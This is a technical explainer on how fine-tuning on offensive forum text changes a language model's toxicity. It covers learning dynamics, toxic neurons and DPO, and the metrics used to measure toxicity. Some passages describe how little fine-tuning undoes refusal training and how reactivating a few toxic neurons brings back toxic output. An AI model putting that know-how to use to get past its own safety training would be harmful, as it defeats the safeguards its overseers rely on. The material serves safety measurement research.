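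Fine-tuning on text from an offensive forum can change both how often a model mentions a group and how often it attacks that group when it does. These changes multiply under the chain rule of probability. If a model mentions Ruritanians in 1% of its continuations and attacks them in 5% of those, it attacks them in 0.05% of all continuations. If fine-tuning doubles the mentions and raises the hostile share to 50%, that figure rises to 1%, a twentyfold increase.

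Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, measured topic and style separately. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2 on up to a million biomedical abstracts. They then had ChatGPT rewrite passages, changing only one of topic, style or facts each time. Comparing a model's probabilities for the original and the rewrite shows how strongly it favours, for example, academic prose over casual prose with the same content.

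When Zhang and Wu fine-tuned language models on biomedical abstracts, topic and style accounted for most of the change in the models' predictions, and factual knowledge for only a small part. Styles further from the abstracts lost more probability, so rap lyrics fell further than casual writing relative to academic prose. The preference for biomedical topics grew by about the same amount whatever the style, and the preference for academic style grew by about the same amount whatever the topic. If offensive text has the same effect, a model could learn a forum's choice of targets and its swearing more or less separately. This is an extrapolation, since their smaller tests used legal text and product reviews.

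Forum data can also change the format of a model's answers, even when the task calls for something else. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) describes attempts to have Llama 2 13B write civil replies to toxic Reddit comments. To make it sound like a member of the community, the researchers fine-tuned some versions on about 7,500 comment-and-reply pairs from political forums, 19% of which Perspective scored as toxic. This fine-tuning multiplied the odds of a toxic reply by 4.7.

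Fine-tuning also made the models sound less like moderators. Without it, replies averaged 56 tokens and always contained some sign of moderation, such as an appeal to a norm. A version fine-tuned on the Reddit pairs and on MultiCONAN, a set of written rebuttals to hate speech, averaged 19 tokens. About 80% of its replies had no sign of moderation, and 13% were toxic. In statistical models of all 6,912 replies, the rise in toxicity came from the Reddit pairs alone, while the loss of moderation came mainly from MultiCONAN, whose rebuttals argue against a message without addressing its author. Less polite phrasing is therefore not a reliable sign that a model has become more toxic. The toxicity figures are based on Perspective's general score, so they do not show whether the new toxic replies attacked groups or only contained swearing.

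### Why the shift depends on the prompt

In the toy example, training moved the logits of one context directly. In a real network, all contexts share the same weights, so a training step on one post changes predictions everywhere, though by very different amounts. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, provide a framework for this. In the form in which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, restates it, the effect of training on context x and next token y on the predictions for another prompt x′ is approximately

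change in log P(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and G is the gradient with respect to the logits, derived above. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how much a weight change that alters the logits for x also alters those for x′. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1.

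The effect of fine-tuning depends on the prompt mainly through K. K is large when a prompt uses the weights in much the same way as the training posts, and what the model learned from those posts then carries over to its predictions for that prompt. If K is close to zero, those predictions hardly change. A political rant is probably closer to hate-forum posts than a recipe is, so a fine-tuned model may complete recipes as before but continue the rant very differently. The average change over one set of prompts may therefore not hold for another.

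Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, extend the framework from single tokens to whole continuations. They define S as the probability that a model's continuation is acceptable, by whatever standard the researcher chooses, and derive how a small training step changes S. Two factors in their formula help explain why this change differs between prompts.

One factor is S(1 − S), which is largest when the outcome is most uncertain, at S = 0.5. It equals 0.25 there and about 0.01 at S = 0.99. Other things being equal, the probability of an offensive continuation therefore changes about 25 times as fast for a prompt that the model already continues offensively half the time as for one that it continues offensively one time in a hundred. Testing only on innocuous prompts could miss the beginning of a shift.

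The other factor is the probability of reaching a given point in the text. A change to the first token affects every continuation, while a change to the fifteenth affects only those that share the same first fourteen tokens, so early tokens have the most influence. In an instruction-tuned model, early tokens determine whether the response opens as a refusal, which may be why a modest amount of fine-tuning can undo so much of the model's training to refuse.

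Zhang and Wu's measurements are consistent with this. In their models, the new preferences for topic and style were by far the strongest in the first ten tokens of a text, where 1,000 to 10,000 documents were enough to teach them. Beyond the hundredth token the preferences were much weaker, but they kept growing with more data. A forum's influence should therefore be clearer after a short or empty prompt than after a long one that has already established another topic and tone.

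A base model can produce some toxic text without a hostile prompt or fine-tuning. Gehman and colleagues had five models generate text from only a start-of-text marker. Each reached an expected maximum toxicity above 0.5 within 100 samples, and GPT-2 reached 0.65. CTRL-WIKI, a model they set to write in the style of Wikipedia, scored far lower.

Huang and colleagues assume in their derivation that the relative pattern of similarities in K stays roughly stable during training, which is more plausible for short runs than long ones. In a large language model, K is too big to measure in full. Their experiments test whether models behave as the theory predicts, without measuring its terms directly.

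### Learning rate, epochs and the share of offensive data

In the toy example, the learning rate determines the size of each step, the number of epochs (passes through the corpus) determines the number of steps, and the share of offensive text determines the probabilities that training moves toward. If abusive posts make up only a tenth of the training data and the rest matches what the model already expects, the frequency of the swear word in the mixture is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.043, and that of the slur is 0.014. The first step is also only a tenth as large as it would be with only abusive posts. With enough training, the swear word would still become about twice as common as before.

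A model can often tell abusive posts from ordinary text after a few words, though this calculation assumes it cannot. It can then learn to continue abusive posts abusively and ordinary text as before, so the ordinary text dilutes the abuse much less than the calculation suggests. Zhang and Wu mixed Wikipedia articles into their biomedical data, which reduced the learned preferences only to a limited extent. They concluded that removing most of the preference might take so much general text that training would become uneconomic.

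They also found that the preferences for topic and style grew with the learning rate, with no sign of levelling off, while fact learning stayed about the same. These preferences also grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each tenfold increase in data added a similar amount. Someone who fine-tunes on a forum to learn what its members believe would do better with a low learning rate, since a high one strengthens the preference for the forum's topics and style without adding knowledge.

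The toy example assumes that a context recurs many times, but in a small corpus almost any context of more than a few words occurs only once. The corpus frequency is then 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. During the first epoch, the model learns general tendencies because its shared weights average over many similar contexts. Over many epochs on the same posts, it can memorise them, driving the probabilities of their exact words towards 1. It then reproduces particular insults after familiar openings, which is different from being more abusive in general.

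A pretraining experiment shows the effect of the data share most clearly. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, from scratch on filtered web text plus posts from 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the data. The amount of web text stayed constant, so any change came from the added posts. With 10% 4chan data, average toxicity on a scale of 0 to 100 rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen prompts and from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. Toxicity kept rising up to a share of 20%. The loss on ordinary web text rose only from 2.60 to 2.62, so a developer who monitored only that loss would have seen almost no sign of a problem.

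### Vectors inside the network that promote toxic words

So far, the changes in the logits have come from weights in general. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the particular parts of GPT-2 medium that produce toxic words. The model has 24 layers, each with a block called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, that contains 4,096 neurons. At each position the network carries a running list of 1,024 numbers, the residual stream x, from which it finally computes the logits. Each neuron adds something to this stream:

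contribution of neuron i = mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

The value vector vᵢ is fixed after training and determines which tokens the neuron promotes. The key vector kᵢ determines which contexts activate the neuron, and the function σ keeps the activation mᵢ close to zero unless x and kᵢ match. If e_w is the vector the model stores for token w, the neuron adds roughly mᵢ(e_w · vᵢ) to that token's logit. A logit can therefore rise because a value vector has changed or because a neuron has become more active.

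Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using the final residual stream. It was 94% accurate, and its weights give a direction that represents toxicity. They then selected the 128 value vectors closest to that direction. The tokens that the top vectors promote are mostly swear words, insults and sexual terms, though one vector promotes words like "hypocritical" and "arrogant". These tokens reflect profanity and personal abuse much more than hatred of groups, and this kind of search might not find whatever a model uses to write implicit hate.

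Subtracting the vectors makes GPT-2's output less toxic. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity, the model's average toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting a single toxic value vector from the residual stream in the last layer lowered the score to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245. Perplexity rose slightly, from 21.7 to about 23.5.

Lee and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to prefer harmless continuations over toxic ones. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed. The toxic value vectors stayed almost identical and only became less active, because many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the residual stream away from the region that activates them. To test this explanation, the researchers multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten, so that they would activate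 more readily. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above where it had started, with no loss of fluency.

DPO bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it. Lee and colleagues studied the change mainly in GPT-2 medium, though the abstract of the published version also names Llama 2 7B.

### Disputes over where toxicity is located

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, dispute part of this account. They ran the original models, without DPO, but set the activations of the toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If dampening these neurons were the main mechanism, this should have reproduced most of the reduction in toxicity. Adjusting the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity reproduced 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. The share was highest in GPT-2 medium, the small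 2019 model for which Lee and colleagues had developed the original explanation, but even there about three quarters of the effect remained unexplained.

Yang and colleagues found the remainder spread over all the MLP neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of them pushed less towards toxicity than before and the others pushed more, for a small net reduction. Toxicity was reduced by neurons whose value vectors point towards it becoming less active, and by neurons whose vectors point away from it becoming more active. Yang and colleagues split each of these groups by whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before DPO. Copying the changes in all four resulting groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and somewhat less in Llama and Gemma.

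Lee and colleagues' reactivation result holds despite this criticism, because a few neurons can be enough to bring toxic text back even if reducing their activation was only a small part of what removed it. The two papers give different explanations of how DPO works, but both find that it leaves the value vectors nearly unchanged.

Later work also supports the view that toxicity is distributed across the network. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) treats toxicity as a subspace, a set of directions shared by value vectors across the network, rather than as a list of separate neurons. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that an approach like RMU worked poorly on toxicity. RMU is meant to remove dangerous knowledge by scrambling a model's internal state when it reads text on the unwanted subject. The paper attributes the poor results to toxicity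 being spread over many layers and proposes an objective that acts on several layers at once.

These experiments all study how to make a model less toxic, so they are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning that makes it more toxic. A model pretrained on the web already has vectors that promote offensive words, and the experiments make it plausible that fine-tuning on abusive posts mostly makes those vectors easier to activate. That would need few changes to the model, and Zhang and Wu found that models could learn a new topic and style almost as well when less than 0.1% of their weights were trainable as when all of them were. A small LoRA file might therefore be enough to teach a model a forum's writing style.

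Results from Li and colleagues suggest that the effect of fine-tuning also depends on how much abusive text the model has already seen. They compared a model trained without 4chan posts to one trained on data that was 25% 4chan posts, and looked at the 50 tokens closest to each model's internal direction for toxicity. About 6 were toxic in the first model and 11 in the second. Simple probes also detected toxicity slightly more accurately in the second. A model that has seen little abuse may represent it less clearly, so fine-tuning would have to develop that representation further.

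Fine-tuning may not simply be DPO in reverse, because DPO penalizes moving too far from the original model and ordinary fine-tuning usually does not. Lee and colleagues suspect that this penalty is why the changes they saw were small and widely spread. They conjecture that ordinary fine-tuning may make larger changes in fewer places, perhaps in the later layers, as an earlier study of synthetic tasks had found. Comparing a model's value vectors and activations before and after training on a hate forum would test this.

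Huang and colleagues provide evidence that training leaves traces that do not show in a model's behaviour. They trained models on one kind of text, reversed the effect with a second round of training, and then trained them on the first kind again. Models relearned faster when the first round had been longer, even though they all started the last round with about the same scores. This held for safe answers to harmful requests and for positive or negative film reviews. If it also holds for hateful text, a model that scores as non-toxic after retraining could become toxic again with less data than a model that had never learned to write such text.

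## Measuring toxicity from token probabilities

Researchers can look for the effects of fine-tuning in a model's next-token probabilities without generating any text. Running a model once over a text gives the full distribution over next tokens at every position, as Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi point out in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (2024). A sampled continuation gives only one draw from each distribution.

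### Probability mass on a word list

The simplest measure is the total probability that a model gives to the words on a list L as the next token after a prompt c:

mass(L | c) = Σ P(w | c), summed over every word w in L

Averaging this over many prompts, before and after fine-tuning, shows how much probability has moved towards the listed words. In the invented example below, a researcher keeps swear words and slurs on separate lists.

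| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swear words | 0.0200 | 0.0600 | 3.0 |
| Slurs | 0.0005 | 0.0100 | 20.0 |
| Both lists pooled | 0.0205 | 0.0700 | 3.4 |

Pooling the lists would hide a twentyfold rise in slurs. The pooled probability mass rises about 3.4-fold, which is close to the rise in swearing because swear words made up 98% of that mass before training.

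Sampling would also measure this rise poorly. If the researcher drew one next token for each of 1,000 prompts, the expected number of slurs would be 0.5 before training and 10 after. About 61% of such experiments would produce no slurs before training, making it impossible to calculate the ratio. With the token probabilities, the researcher can calculate it exactly for the chosen prompts.

Token probabilities describe the model before any decoding rule applies. Under nucleus sampling, a slur in the discarded tail never appears, even if fine-tuning has raised its probability twentyfold. An average over prompts can also mislead. A mean slur mass of 0.010 could come from a small probability after every prompt or from a near-certain slur after one prompt in a hundred, perhaps one that introduces a quotation. Reporting the median and the highest values alongside the mean would distinguish these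 cases.

Words that the model splits into several tokens cause a worse problem. The probability of such a word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each given the pieces before it, and the first piece may also begin harmless words. Suppose that a slur has two pieces. The first has a probability of 0.004 both before and after training, but the probability that the second follows it rises from 0.05 to 0.90. The slur becomes 18 times as likely, but a measure based only on first pieces does not change. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi acknowledge that the beginning of an unwanted phrase can have an acceptable continuation, although they treat such phrases as unwanted from the first token for simplicity. Calculating the probability of the whole word avoids the error but takes more computation.

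The measured probability of a slur also depends on which spellings are counted. Capitalised forms and those with a leading space are often separate tokens, and forum users replace letters with digits or asterisks to get past moderators. Fine-tuning on their posts could move probability from the standard spelling to the disguised one, so that the measured probability falls even though the model uses the slur more often.

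Even if a word list includes every spelling, the total probability of the listed words doesn't show whether a model would use them to attack someone. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) notes that one widely used list of banned words includes "tied up" and "sex". This measure also misses implicit hate, and it counts a slur quoted in a news report the same as one used as an insult.

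### The likelihood of a hateful sentence

A fixed sentence can test for implicit hate, because it need not contain any listed word. The log-probability of a sentence s with n tokens, after a prompt c, is

log P(s | c) = Σₜ log P(sₜ | c, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

A sentence's probability means little on its own. The same hostility can be expressed in so many ways that any particular sentence is extremely unlikely, even from a very hateful model. Length also has a large effect. If every token has a probability of 0.1, a ten-token sentence has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and a twenty-token sentence 10⁻²⁰. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens makes sentences of different lengths easier to compare, but it also dilutes a change in the probability of only one or two decisive words.

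Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, faced a similar choice when they measured how readily models gave instructions for making dangerous chemicals. They could compute the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions in a single pass, but it might not reflect how likely a model was to give useful instructions in other words. The probability of a key word within that sentence was higher and took no more compute, but it assumed the model had already written the words before it. Sampling many responses came closest to measuring how often models gave such instructions, but took the most compute. The same trade-offs apply to hate speech, especially with instruction-tuned models, which may give a hostile word almost no probability at the start of a reply and much more once a hostile sentence has begun.

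Comparing two models on the same sentence is more informative than a single score. The log-likelihood ratio is

LLR(s) = log P_fine-tuned(s | c) − log P_original(s | c)

A positive log ratio means that fine-tuning made the sentence more likely. Much of what makes a sentence likely or unlikely for any model, such as its grammar or a rare name, cancels out. The log ratio is a sum over tokens, so a researcher can see whether the increase came from the group's name, the accusation or the informal style.

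The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) needs a control, because fine-tuning on a forum makes all forum-like text more likely. If the earlier example of implicit hate, "Ruritanians are charming, but it would be unwise to give one a position of trust", has an LLR of 6.0, the fine-tuned model gives it about 400 times the original probability. A friendly version, which recommends giving a Ruritanian a position of trust, might have an LLR of 4.5, a ninetyfold increase. The difference of 1.5 means that the odds of the hostile version over the friendly one have risen about 4.5-fold. Most of the 400-fold increase came from what the two sentences share, such as their subject.

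The LLR also grows with sentence length. A gain of 0.3 per token adds up to 6.0 over twenty tokens and 3.0 over ten, so the control should have about as many tokens as the hostile sentence. Neither sentence should appear in the training corpus, because the model may have memorised it.

### Sentences that differ only in the group

Another kind of control keeps the statement but changes the group it describes. For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) paid American crowdworkers to write a sentence that expressed or contradicted a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, then copy it, replacing that group with an advantaged one. Other annotators checked the 2,000 pairs, and 1,508 remained. These cover nine characteristics, including race, religion and disability.

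The researchers built the test for masked models such as BERT, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. For each sentence S, they hid one shared word at a time and added up the log-probabilities:

score(S) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | all other words in S)

Here the uᵢ are the words the two sentences share. The sum leaves out the words that identify the group, because a common name such as John would otherwise score higher than a rare one. The result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyping sentence has the higher score. A model with no overall preference would get 50%. BERT got 60.5%, RoBERTa 64.1% and ALBERT, another masked model, 67.0%.

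Models that write continuations see only the words to the left, and Nangia and colleagues knew of no reliable way to compute the same score for them. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, a 2025 survey, notes that researchers can use ordinary log-probabilities with such models instead. That brings back the problem of common and rare names, unless the group's name opens the sentence. In that case it is enough to score the words that follow:

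gap = log P(rest of sentence | group A) − log P(rest of sentence | group B)

If the gap for a hostile sentence widens after fine-tuning, the model now associates the hostility more strongly with group A. The gap does not change merely because the model mentions group A more often.

The published pairs have several problems. One example in the paper contrasts people from the Middle East with people from "the Canada", so a model could prefer the first sentence for its grammar. Another contrasts mentally ill people with white people, which mixes disability with race. According to the survey, short, isolated sentences cannot capture bias that depends on context. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model may be biased even if neither CrowS-Pairs nor StereoSet, a similar dataset, detects it. The stereotypes are also American, and some categories are small. With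 only 60 disability pairs, a model that chose at random would score about 5 percentage points away from 50% on average, and 13 or more points away about one time in twenty.

The percentage has two further weaknesses in studies of offensive fine-tuning. It counts slight and overwhelming preferences equally, so a model's existing preferences could become much stronger without changing its score. Measuring the average gap avoids this problem. The percentage also compares groups with each other, so a model trained to attack every group equally could score a perfect 50%. Comparing each hostile sentence with a friendly one about the same group addresses this.

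### Asking a model whether a text is toxic

Schick and colleagues used token probabilities in a different way, which they call self-diagnosis. They put a text in quotation marks, added a question such as whether it contained a threat, and read the model's probabilities for the next word:

P(attribute | text) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.12 and "No" 0.28, the result is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.28) = 0.30. Dividing by the sum removes the effect of other words the model might begin its answer with. Changing the description in the question gives separate scores for swearing and for hateful language about someone's identity, with no extra training.

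The researchers tested this on sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts*. For each of six attributes, they took the 10,000 sentences that Perspective scored highest and the 10,000 it scored lowest. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 72.7% accuracy, and T5, with 11 billion, reached 87.3%. Sentences from the two ends of the scale are easier to classify than typical ones, and the labels came from Perspective, so a model could score well partly by repeating Perspective's mistakes. Removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" from the prompt made almost all the models much less accurate.

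In a fine-tuning study, the same unmodified model should judge the text from both the original and fine-tuned versions. If each version judges its own text, a change in the score could come from the text or from the judge. Having both versions judge the same set of texts tests whether training on abuse has affected a model's ability to recognise it.

### Outputs too rare to sample

Token probabilities are most useful for measuring rare outputs. An output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Estimating its rate to within about 10% takes around 100 occurrences, or a million samples. The usual 25 continuations per prompt are far too few, because even if none of them is toxic, the true rate for that prompt could still be as high as 11%.

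A single forward pass through a language model gives the exact probability of a specified next token, however small. The probability that the model will write something hateful cannot be computed this way, because nobody can list every hateful continuation. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several ways to estimate such probabilities with less sampling.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a given token would be a model's top choice on random inputs. They used models with one, two or four layers. The true probabilities, which they obtained from about 4.3 billion inputs, ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, but each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. The best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that favours the rare output and then reweights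 the results to correct for this. On the four-layer model, the best one was typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with 14 for always guessing the same number. The factor of 5 is optimistic because Wu and Hilton first used known answers to adjust the method's estimates.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the test without that adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and returned zero. A method that extrapolates from the model's internal activations avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities. The paper's own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, even the "true" values are based on about four observations, so they are uncertain by nearly half. All of these results come from single tokens in tiny models, so they may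 not apply to hateful sentences in a large model.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to full responses. They altered an instruction-tuned model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse, sampled from this unsafe version q, and weighted each harmful response x by how likely the original model p was to write it:

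estimate = (1/k) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c)] · harmful(xᵢ)

The last term is 1 if a judge model finds the response harmful and 0 otherwise. The weight is a likelihood ratio like the one above, without the logarithm. Angell and colleagues mention fine-tuning as another way to make the unsafe version. A model fine-tuned on hate speech could therefore help estimate how rarely the original model writes such text.

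The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison excluded every request for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful response, so the method's accuracy on the rarest cases is unknown. The estimates also depended heavily on wording. For a question about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B was about 1 in 8 million, but it was 28% for the most effective of 25 paraphrases. A very low estimate for one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe on that subject.

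*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of toxic text using only the original model, without an unsafe version. The method generates many continuations in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished texts by the model's internal state and, later, by a toxicity score. It copies texts in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the texts' weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is the combined weight of the toxic texts.

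The table compares methods on two models, a very small one that writes children's stories and Llama 3.1 8B, which was given requests for hateful or harassing content. Twisted SMC is an earlier method that learns to guide sampling toward the target texts. The figures after ± show how much the estimates varied from run to run. The last row shows how much estimates from ordinary sampling would vary with the same number of samples, N, calculated as √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the reference value.

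| | Toxic story (×10⁻⁵) | Hate or harassment |
|---|---|---|
| Reference value | 1.24 | 3.79% |
| Twisted SMC | 1.37 ± 4.31 | 0.79% ± 0.42 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 ± 3.72 | 2.13% ± 0.72 |
| Liu and colleagues' method, a leading version | 1.29 ± 2.00 | 3.19% ± 0.76 |
| Ordinary sampling (calculated) | 1.24 ± 2.94 | 3.79% ± 0.60 |

On the story task, the new method roughly halves the number of samples needed, but the error in a single run can still easily exceed the value being estimated. The averages over 40 runs look very accurate, but the reference value is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million and is uncertain by more than a quarter. On the hate task, where the rate is 4%, all three specialised methods underestimate the rate. Ordinary sampling would do about as well as the best of them, so there is little reason to use anything more complicated at that rate.

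Liu and colleagues' method has another advantage for hate speech, where definitions often change. When they lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, most versions of their method could reuse the old samples with errors of 1 to 2%. The other two methods had targeted only texts that met the original definition, and their estimates were about 60% too low.

Jones and colleagues forecast how likely the worst prompt is to produce an unwanted output when a model receives far more prompts than anyone can test. They compute the probability p of that output for each test prompt, convert it to −log(−log p), fit a straight line through the ten highest values against the logarithm of their rarity, and extend the line to get the forecast. For dangerous chemical and biological instructions, forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers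 of ten, a factor of about 50, so some were badly wrong. Jones and colleagues also assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts, which is doubtful if users try to provoke a model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, another 2026 paper, offers a more general framework for generating rare outputs, estimating their probabilities and analysing the errors.

Most of these methods require the model's weights, or at least its token probabilities, which many companies withhold. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use only the responses in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They generate random prompts with an open model, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, search for similar prompts and repeat. They then multiply the shares that pass each stage to estimate the probability of a response as extreme as those in the final stage. They obtained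 estimates for models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 queries. However, they measured overlong and repetitive responses, not toxicity. Their probabilities also apply to artificial prompts, so they are not estimates of how often ordinary users would see such responses.

### When to use probabilities instead of samples

Token probabilities are the better choice for questions about specific words or sentences. They can show whether a slur has become more likely before it appears in any sample, and whether the probabilities of swearing and slurs have risen by different factors. With suitable controls, they can also show whether a hostile statement has become more likely about one group than another, and which token accounts for the change. Because the measurements contain no sampling noise, comparing them on the same prompts can reveal small shifts between stages of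 training.

Sampling is better than token probabilities for measuring how much of a model's output attacks people. A complete continuation can contain hostility missed by word lists and test sentences, or show that a slur was part of a quotation the writer went on to condemn. Sampled text also reflects the decoding settings that determine what users see. For a closed model that returns only text, sampling is usually the only option.

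## Measuring toxicity by scoring sampled continuations

To measure how often a model writes offensive text, researchers usually have it continue many prompts and score the continuations with a classifier. Most studies of toxic fine-tuning borrow their prompts or their metrics from *RealToxicityPrompts*, which Gehman and colleagues published in 2020.

### The RealToxicityPrompts procedure

Gehman and colleagues split the OpenWebText corpus into sentences and scored each one with Perspective. Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so to include enough of them, they drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, 100,000 in all. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. About 99,000 remained after they removed non-English text and a few very long prompts. Of these, 21,744 scored 0.5 or more and count as toxic.

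A model then writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores every continuation without its prompt. The full set of prompts yields about 2.5 million scores per model.

The label "non-toxic" describes only the half-sentence the model sees. Half of the original sentences scored 0.5 or more, but only 22% of the prompts did, so more than a third of the non-toxic prompts must be openings of sentences that scored as toxic when complete. Some of these break off just before the offensive part. Gehman and colleagues looked at the prompts that led every model to write something highly toxic, and found that the innocent-looking ones tended to end with an opening quotation mark or partway through a stock phrase with a vulgar ending. The non-toxic prompts are therefore more likely than ordinary web text to lead a model to write something toxic.

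### Three summaries of the same scores

Researchers reduce the scores to one of three numbers. The invented example below has three prompts with four continuations each.

| Prompt | Scores of its continuations | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.08 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.02, 0.04, 0.03, 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.70, 0.90, 0.55, 0.20 | 0.90 |

- The toxic fraction is the share of all continuations that score at least 0.5. Here it is 4 out of 12, or 33%.
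- The toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one such continuation. Here it is 2 out of 3, or 67%.
- The expected maximum toxicity is the average of the highest scores, here 0.65.

Gehman and colleagues reported the second and third measures for five models. GPT-1 is OpenAI's 2018 model, trained on books, and CTRL is a 2019 model that takes a code specifying the kind of text to write.

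| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, web text | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

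GPT-2's toxicity probability was 0.48 on non-toxic prompts and 0.33 with no prompt. The 0.48 figure became the usual baseline for later work. GPT-3's results were almost the same, although it has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 tested. Gehman and colleagues suggest that similar training data may explain why the two models behaved alike without a prompt.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a higher Perspective score means the classifier is more certain a text is toxic, not that the text is more severe. A plain insult can easily outscore a veiled threat, so the expected maximum doesn't measure how vile a model's worst output is.

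Both the expected maximum and the toxicity probability also rise with the number of continuations per prompt, because each one is another chance of a high score. HELM, a Stanford benchmark that compares many language models, uses five continuations instead of 25. The original paper may also compare methods using different numbers of continuations. Gehman and colleagues report that PPLM, a method for steering GPT-2 away from toxic text, lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.17. PPLM was so slow that they drew only 10 continuations per prompt, although the table of results gives 25 for every method. If the 0.17 comes from 10 continuations, the figure for 25 could be as high as 0.37.

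### From 0.48 to a rate per continuation

A toxicity probability of 0.48 does not mean that GPT-2 writes something toxic half the time. Suppose that every prompt has the same chance p of a toxic continuation on each try. The chance of at least one in 25 tries is then

0.48 = 1 − (1 − p)²⁵

which gives p = 1 − 0.52^(1/25), or about 2.6%. The same calculation for toxic prompts gives 8.1%. At 2.6% per try, a test with five continuations per prompt would report a toxicity probability of 12% for the same model.

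The true average rate must be higher than 2.6%, however, because some prompts lead to toxic continuations more often than others. A prompt counts once towards the toxicity probability whether it has one toxic continuation or twenty. If toxic continuations are concentrated on a few prompts, most of them add nothing to the probability, so more toxic continuations are needed to reach 0.48.

If a fifth of the prompts have a 20% chance of a toxic continuation per try and the rest have a 1.7% chance, nearly all of the risky prompts and about 35% of the others will have at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. The toxicity probability is then 0.48, but the average rate per try is 5.4%, twice the earlier figure. In the most extreme case, where 48% of prompts always lead to toxic text and the others never do, the average rate would be 48%.

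In mathematical terms, f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)²⁵ is a concave function, one whose slope keeps falling. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is never more than the function of the average:

0.48 = average of f(p) ≤ f(average of p)

Since f rises with p, the average of p must be at least 2.6%.

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) reports a replication that offers a rough check on Gehman and colleagues' results. GPT-2 wrote one continuation per prompt, and 4.2% of the continuations scored 0.5 or more. The paper describes the prompts as non-toxic in one place and as including toxic ones in another. The 4.2% is consistent with either description, since Gehman and colleagues' figures imply a minimum of 3.8% for the full mixture of toxic and non-toxic prompts. The replication also used a later version of Perspective,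 which tends to give lower scores.

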